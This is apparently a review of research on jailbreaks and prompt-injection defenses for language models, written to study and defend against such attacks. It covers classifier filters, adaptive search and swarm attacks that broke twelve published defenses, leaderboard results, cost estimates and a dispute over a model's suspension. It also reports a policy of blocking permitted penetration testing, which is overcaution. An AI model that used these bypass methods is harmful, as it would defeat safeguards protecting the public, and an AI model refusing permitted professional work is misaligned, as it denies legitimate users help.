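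The reduction in computation is much clearer than the gain in robustness. The final system used only 3.5% as much computation for filtering as the old one. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% in their own tests, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The cascade refused less than the final system did. These rates include justified refusals, so the false refusal rates can only be lower.

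An average over all users also doesn't show how much the filters affect people in sensitive fields. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic deliberately enlarged the "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model.

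### Written rules and lessons from attackers

The rules contributed to the filters' success. Sharma and colleagues found that including examples generated from the list of allowed content improved detection of jailbreaks by over 40%, even though those examples contain nothing harmful. The examples help because a filter that confuses harmless chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a lenient threshold to avoid refusing too many harmless requests, which lets more attacks through.

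In early experiments, the team used attack examples alone to train the model to resist successful attacks, but the protection often failed to carry over, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. This was one of the reasons the team built separate filters.

On the other hand, the filters generally became more robust as the team added more kinds of transformation to the training data, including known jailbreak techniques. A larger model that was given a written description of the forbidden content and its likely disguises, but not trained as a filter, did worse than the smaller trained filters. Neither result separates the effect of jailbreak techniques from that of translation and rephrasing, and Cunningham and colleagues didn't retrain their final system without the jailbreak techniques, so the size of each contribution is unknown.

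The exchange classifier needed no new attack examples, but the team built it because attackers had revealed that each of the old filters examined too little of the exchange. Anthropic has continued to rely on such discoveries since deploying its filters. In 2025, it described supporting the filters with a bug bounty, monitoring of public forums and black markets for new jailbreaks, and rapid response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also had Claude assess each conversation after answering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful. The self-assessments also exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

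The rules seem to have helped most with defining which topics to block and limiting false refusals, while attackers supplied much of the knowledge about how people disguise those topics. Some of that knowledge generalized, since the filters stopped most of the held-out techniques in the automated test. The attacks that forced the 2026 redesign came from people who had studied the filters, and Anthropic learned of those attacks only by letting people try to get past the filters.

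## Twelve published defenses retested by adaptive attackers

Anthropic paid people to attack its filters and used what it learned to redesign them, but few published defenses have been tested this way. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations attacked twelve published defenses, choosing for each one the methods they thought most likely to work.

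### The defenses and the attackers

Ten of the twelve defenses faced prompt injection, and the other two faced jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. The user has done nothing wrong, so the model should ignore the planted instructions and finish the user's task. The defenses fall into four groups:

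- Prompting defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a protective prompt that its developers optimized against jailbreaks.
- Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model through training. StruQ and Meta SecAlign use examples of planted instructions.
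- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters.
- Data Sentinel and MELON use hidden checks. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while reading the untrusted text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent again with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent repeats any of its actions.

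Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and circuit breakers involve no training on attacks. Seven of the other eight defenses do involve such training, and Google hasn't published how it built the eighth, Model Armor.

Most of the automated attacks came from two systems. One was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five tries per target. The other revised earlier attacks to find better ones, using up to 800 queries on each of 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes.

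### Static and adaptive results

Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defenses tested on AgentDojo, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Meta SecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which one standard AgentDojo attack succeeded, followed by the share in which the search succeeded. Meta SecAlign is itself a model, so it has its own column. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks Gemini completed with each defense.

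| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static / adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: static / adaptive | Meta SecAlign 70B: static / adaptive | Tasks Gemini completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 5% / 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 1% / 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 4% / 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% / 90% | 0% / 81% | 6% / 94% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% / 94% | 0% / 75% | 4% / 95% | 72% |
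| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 0% / 64% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% / 90% | 0% / 56% | 4% / 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 84% | 58% |

The other four defenses faced the learning attacker on different tests. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against StruQ, Data Sentinel and circuit breakers.

The rise from 1% to 99% for Spotlighting comes from tests on Meta SecAlign, where static attacks had a low success rate even without Spotlighting. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%, so a static test would already have shown that it did little. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded even with no defense, so it couldn't show whether any of the defenses helped.

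The adaptive results suggest that some of the defenses helped. The search succeeded in 75% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini alone, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Its results vary a lot from run to run, so part of the difference may be chance. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defenses add no robustness, which fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-5 Mini results. They expect that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

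PIGuard was the most resistant filter, but attacks on Gemini still succeeded 71% of the time, and the filter cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Successful attack searches on Gemini took a median of 46 queries against PIGuard and 14 against Spotlighting. A determined attacker could make that many queries in either case. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 queries.

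The search often succeeded without information about how a defense worked, though that information helped. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, its attack success rate was 76% with no information about the defense and 95% with a full description.

### People against automated search

People and the search attacked the same 29 combinations of scenario, defense and model. Every combination had at least one person who succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares one run of the search with up to several hundred people. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

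The competition results also look very different depending on whether the attack success rate counts attempts or targets. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. MELON still failed by the stricter measure, which counts targets, because at least one submission got through. But an average participant would have needed about 250 submissions to succeed instead of nine, which might discourage a casual attacker.

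Automated attackers have since improved. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. The model succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. The scenarios came from a public competition in late 2025 and were unlike those in GPT-Red's training.

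### Attacks inside the training loop

Nasr and colleagues conclude that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the trainer optimizes the attacks inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there. They base this on image classifiers, which Mądry's method trains this way. The conclusion would be too strong as a claim about all defenses, because randomized smoothing protects image classifiers within its certified radius without any attacks in training.

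Their experiments don't test this conclusion on language models, because none of the twelve defenses trains the protected model against attacks optimized as training proceeds. The closest is Data Sentinel, whose developers trained the detector, a separate language model, with a min-max objective like Mądry's. The learning attacker still beat it every time. This result fits the conclusion if the successful attacks were of a kind that the search during training never produced, which seems likely.

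Researchers had already trained language models against attacks generated during training, as with R2D2, but OpenAI did this on a much larger scale with GPT-Red. It trained GPT-Red, the attacker, together with a varied group of defenders. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful injections, and the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their tasks. The run used about as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that on its hardest test of injections written by the user, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The two models probably differ in other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement. Wallace and colleagues still call robustness "far from solved".

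A smaller experiment suggests that generated attacks also need variety. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained a small Qwen model on attacks generated by an attacker that learns. The success rate of attacks from a held-out family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, because the attacker had settled on two patterns and the model had learned to recognize only those.

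RETA rewards the attacker for strategies that a dictionary of earlier ones explains poorly. Its developers took this idea from Dabas and colleagues. RETA also trains the model to check that each action follows from the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded against the trained model at most 10% of the time. RETA collects its training attacks in advance against a frozen model, so this result is evidence against the view that attacks must be optimized against the model as it trains. But RETA's developers ran the test themselves, on only 40 cases.

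### What the twelve leave out

The scores aren't comparable between defenses, because the tests and attack methods differed. Some attackers also had more information than an ordinary user would. The search could use each filter's confidence score and whether the filter had raised an alarm, and the learning attacker's feedback included the probability the model gave to the desired output. The people in the competition had much less information and didn't even know whether a defense was active, but they still broke every defense they tried.

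The study did not include constitutional classifiers or a language model trained like GPT-5.6, so it can't show whether the best attack-free defenses do better or worse than the best attack-trained ones. Both kinds failed among the defenses it did include.

The team also left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Planted instructions can't change a plan that already exists, so most of the chosen attacks would certainly have failed. This is a much stronger reason to expect protection than any of the twelve defenses has. But such an agent can't do tasks where the next step depends on what it reads.

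### Ten tries instead of hundreds

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tests a defense that combines Spotlighting, a safety reminder and a final step in which the model reviews its own answer. A black-box attacker had only ten tries at each of 300 harmful requests. Each cell gives the share of requests on which a single standard prompt succeeded, the share on which the attacker succeeded within ten tries, and the false refusal rate on XSTest.

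| Defense | Qwen2.5 7B: static / ten tries / false refusals | Llama 3.1 8B: static / ten tries / false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% / 74.3% / 9.6% | 21.7% / 47.7% / 8.0% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% / 60.3% / 10.8% | 8.0% / 16.3% / 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% / 56.7% / 12.4% | 7.0% / 31.3% / 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% / 45.0% / 19.6% | 4.0% / 11.7% / 25.6% |

On Llama, the reminder and Spotlighting performed equally well in the static test, but Spotlighting failed about twice as often as the reminder against the ten-try attacker. The reminder also led to many more false refusals.

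Most of the rise in successful attacks came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, the attacker beat the layered defense on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it knew only that each attempt had failed, a difference that could be due to chance. Hiding a model's replies would therefore do little to stop this attacker, and a static test could capture much of the effect by allowing more attempts.

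A retest of seven of the twelve defenses on small models, by He and colleagues, also found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks than Nasr's team did. On Qwen, the strongest static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. The real gap may be even smaller, because the static figure covers 420 cases while the adaptive figure covers only 40, which were chosen because they were vulnerable.

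Adaptive attacks can succeed often even when adaptation adds little. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave attackers ten rounds against defenses for web-browsing agents, and the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. But fixed attacks also succeeded at least 87% of the time against most of these defenses. One exception was SnapGuard, where the success rate against one type of agent rose from 16% with fixed attacks to 81% with adaptive ones.

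Zhang and colleagues then trained a detector on their own fixed attack pages. The attack success rate on those pages fell to zero, but the detector raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of similar harmless pop-ups. They do not report testing the retrained detector against an adaptive attack.

### Stronger attackers and longer campaigns

The attacker's skill can matter as much as the number of queries. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* by Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), 16 cooperating agents at Google DeepMind attacked each of 100 scenarios with up to 320 queries. The planted instructions asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, so a model couldn't resist the attack just by refusing harmful requests. The team turned off the protections that Google runs outside the model.

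When Gemini 4 Argon played both attacker and defender, the attack succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% within 320. Three weaker Gemini attackers never beat Argon within 150 queries, so a test with any of them would have made it look unbreakable. Three leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3, failed in 99% of scenarios at the full budget.

A limit on queries per scenario also doesn't account for what an attacker learns from earlier scenarios. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries when it started each one without saved strategies, and in 95% when it could save successful strategies for later scenarios.

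Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that attacks tuned on small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5. An attacker would need to query GPT-5 itself, which would give OpenAI a chance to notice the attack.

Some adaptive tests fail without showing anything about the defense. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, reports a test with a learning attacker. In most cases the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this in the method's favor, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

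Defenses outside the model have held up better in early tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests Progent, which restricts what an agent can do. Progent lowered the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the paper tried only one adaptive attack, made by hand, and it calls the contrast with other defenses "suggestive, not conclusive".

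*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports longer campaigns of up to 500 attack rounds. The strongest defenses that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, so a 200-round test would have missed the failure. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but filtering for a specific, known secret is easier than filtering for every kind of harmful advice.

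## Deployed models under outside attack in 2026

Most of the twelve defenses that Nasr's team broke were single techniques. Companies protect their most capable models with several defenses at once, and an outsider can attack only the combination. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, ran the same attacks against models from four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of reliable ways past the defenses of two of the models and none past those of the other two.

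### One set of attacks, four models

The team had black-box access through the companies' paid developer APIs. It built its attacks from 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The team tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of a domain's requests, or 54 of 72. Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and continued only if it worked on at least four. An attack with a true success rate of 75%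 passes this screen about 97% of the time, so the screen should have removed very few universal jailbreaks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert choices | Average spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
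| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

Against Grok, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's choices were universal jailbreaks. The expert succeeded most often in the domains where random search did best, which suggests that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more thoroughly rather than finding different ones.

The experiment tests new combinations much more than new ideas. Timm and colleagues adapted published techniques because companies quickly block exact copies, but the developers could have known nearly all of the components. If Dabas and colleagues are right that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills, resisting such combinations is very useful. But the team used only static attacks. It considers attacks that adjust to the target's responses especially effective against the best-defended models, but left them out because running them on this scale would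 have cost too much.

Automated judges scored the responses, and people checked a sample of 600. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The missed successes matter most in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. In the biology part of the sample, the judges missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and fall short of the threshold for a universal jailbreak. The judges can't miss that many successes for every attack, because they detected ten universal biology jailbreaks in the expert-guided test of an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the zero counts in biology are less certain for Grok and Gemini than for Claude and GPT, because people found no real successes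 when they checked 200 responses from slightly older Claude and GPT models.

The team didn't test harmless requests, so its results don't include false refusal rates. A model with no universal jailbreaks may still answer some dangerous questions without any attack. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models on that test refused over 90%.

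FAR.AI promised to add new models as companies release them. The July results cover only models available then, and newer ones such as Gemini 4 Argon may do better or worse.

### The estimate of more than $14,000

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in this way, if one exists. The estimate starts from the fact that the search found none. If each random combination has a probability *p* of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that 1,000 combinations include none is

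$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. Timm and colleagues could therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 3 combinations in 1,000 work. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker would try about 333 combinations, on average, before finding one that works.

The attacker also has to make sure that an attack is reliable. The team calculates that this takes 103 attempts per combination, which gives

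$$333\times103\times\text{price per attempt}\approx\$14{,}200.$$

The price per attempt that fits this total is about 41 cents.

The result is an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations produce a universal jailbreak, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100.

A more serious problem is that a sensible attacker wouldn't make 103 attempts with every combination. Timm and colleagues describe an attacker who makes eight attempts with each, drops the combinations that fail, and fully tests only the rest. Nearly every combination would fail this screen against Claude and GPT, so the bound should be far lower, but the technical report gives the same $14,200 with and without screening. With eight attempts per combination instead of 103, the formula gives about $1,100.

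The announcement describes the difference between the $14,000 and Grok's $58 as more than a hundredfold. The $58 is the total spending on Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks found. For an attacker who screens and stops at the first success, the technical report estimates $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The lower bound for the two strongest models, Claude and GPT, is $1,100, so the gap between them and Grok is at least 5 to 11 times. The true gap may be far larger, since these combinations may include no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT. The ranking doesn't depend on these dollar figures, because 63 jailbreaks were found for Grok and none for Claude or GPT.

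### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures robustness by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that gets a model to comply with a high share of a range of forbidden requests. It has not published an exact threshold. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get the earlier model to answer biological misuse requests. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

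This is strong evidence of progress against attackers who adapt, but it comes from one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's tests, Davies gives jailbreak times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably safer, and scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defenses.

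The Institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested by then, and they apparently kept finding them in 2026. According to Penligent, a security company that summarized OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it learned about, and the Institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

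FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks later. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. The Institute's experts could study the system and change their approach. They attacked versions that OpenAI then repaired, and they tested long tasks in which the model used tools. FAR.AI sent fixed prompts in a chat. A skilled team could therefore break a model's defenses in an afternoon even if the model had a perfect result on FAR.AI's test.

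### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how much harm a successful attack on a deployed model could do.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

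Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass that led to the order. Researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers almost nothing new. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These comparisons are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else the method could have made Fable 5 produce, though Anthropic said the method exposed none of the model's unique abilities.

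On the day of the order, Anthropic called the bypass narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and objected that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company added that the government, the UK Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak.

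The government explained much less. Anthropic said the letter containing the order gave no specific details of the security concern. When access returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. According to the newsletter, Lutnick also reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to notify the government of malicious activity. Anthropic reported that the Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". So nearly all the public detail about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in calling it minor.

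Anthropic still trained a new classifier and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. This is rapid response to a known attack, so the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block a different one. The classifier also raised the false refusal rate for ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users with legitimate requests still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

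With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic also began drafting a common way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. The proposal has four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- *Breadth* is the number of different harmful tasks it works for.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack.
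- *Discoverability* is how easily someone else could find or obtain the method.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score higher on the other two criteria, because it seems to have required little skill.

The capability criterion helps set priorities, since a jailbreak that provides only what a search engine already offers is hardly urgent. But it makes the severity of one company's failure depend on other companies' safeguards. If several models are easy to jailbreak, a jailbreak that gets the same help from one more model adds little and scores low, even though the public is no safer. FAR.AI's results suggest that this could happen often.

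Anthropic's caution also affects people who defend computer systems. In a later account of its cyber rules, Anthropic said it expects Fable 5 to block penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission, until the company can better ensure that only known good actors have access.

### Do jailbroken models keep their abilities?

A jailbreak matters less if it also makes the model's answers inaccurate. For example, the attacks that got past Anthropic's first filters made Claude Opus 4's answers much less accurate. A developer might hope that stronger filters will always force attackers to use methods that have this effect.

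In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found less and less reason to hope that jailbreaking a model will also weaken its abilities. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous questions. They measured the share of a model's normal accuracy that each jailbreak removed, so a fall from 80% to 72% counted as a 10% loss.

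Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost 33.1% on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when given the most time to reason. Weaker models often couldn't work out the question in a complicated jailbreak, while stronger ones could work it out and still answer it. The UK Institute likewise found that its universal jailbreaks extracted information about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

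Averages over 28 jailbreaks can mislead, because a serious attacker will choose the best one. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy under Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated black-box attack that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in February 2026. Zhu and colleagues ran the attack against Anthropic's deployed constitutional classifiers. On 25 harmful biology requests, it got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time on the three protected models. The versions of the attack that evaded the classifier best degraded the answers no more than the others did.

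The classifiers did far worse against this attack than Anthropic's bug bounty suggested they would. The bounty relied on human testers, whereas this attack is an automated search that keeps using the classifier's decisions to improve. Fable 5's zero in FAR.AI's table doesn't show that it would resist this attack, because FAR.AI left out this class of attacks and Zhu and colleagues didn't test Fable 5.

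Jailbreaks still hurt performance more on harder tasks. Averaged over all the models, they cut accuracy by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that mostly needed memory. In a preliminary experiment with a longer agentic task, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful fell by 40% on average. The team also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best score, which an attacker without the right answers couldn't always match. Even so, developers can no longer assume that a successful jailbreak will produce useless answers, and Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on that assumption in arguments that a model is safe.

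### Separating the defenses

An outside test can't show which defense protected Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose one company's model refuses 90% of attacks and its filter catches 90% of the rest. Another company's model refuses nothing, but its filter catches 99%. In both cases 1% of attacks get through, so an outsider who sees only whether an attack worked can't distinguish the two.

FAR.AI recorded one partial clue before trying any jailbreaks. It sent its harmful requests in plain form and noted how many the companies' systems rejected before the model wrote anything. The table gives the share rejected, averaged over FAR.AI's two sets of requests, followed by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search with screening.

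| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% / $102 | 1% / $307 | 100% / none found | 1% / none found |
| Biological | 82% / none found | 99% / none found | 100% / none found | 90% / none found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% / $136 | 0% / $393 | 100% / none found | 11% / none found |
| Explosives | 0% / $164 | 0% / $316 | 100% / none found | 8% / none found |
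| Cyber | 0% / $206 | 0% / $581 | 100% / none found | 88% / none found |

Random search found no universal jailbreak wherever a system rejected more than 80% of plain requests before the model started. The clearest case is biology, where even Grok and Gemini blocked most requests. This suggests that a separate filter helps a great deal. But GPT-5.6 Sol rejected almost no chemical requests at that stage and still had no universal jailbreak in that domain, so something later in the system must have stopped those attacks.

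Any of several defenses in OpenAI's system could have stopped the chemical attacks. NeuralTrust, another security company, summarized OpenAI's documentation and lists refusal training, classifiers that read the model's activations and can pause an answer, and a fast topic filter that passes suspicious conversations to a reasoning model. The plain refusals aren't very informative either, because all four models almost always refused when nobody used a jailbreak. Grok, the weakest, answered only 15 of the 360 requests when the team asked each one ten times.

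Fable 5 also combines safety training with classifiers, and Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. In response to a separate jailbreak claim in June, reported by SecurityWeek, Anthropic said its critical safeguards are separate from the model, so getting past the model's refusals doesn't switch them off. FAR.AI's test measures only whether a harmful answer got through, so a company's result doesn't improve if it later detects the attacker and closes the account.

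Patches make the comparison even harder. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, about two weeks after Anthropic had added the classifier that blocks the Amazon method. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses that the UK Institute reported before GPT-5.6's launch. The tested systems therefore included fixes for recent attacks as well as whatever generalized from the original training. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one.

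A developer can measure how much each layer contributes by switching the others off and replaying the same attacks, as Anthropic did with its 2025 prototype. FAR.AI, testing from outside, couldn't do this.

The zeros in FAR.AI's table are also not evidence that a defense can work without attack examples. Anthropic has trained its constitutional classifiers on versions of known jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.
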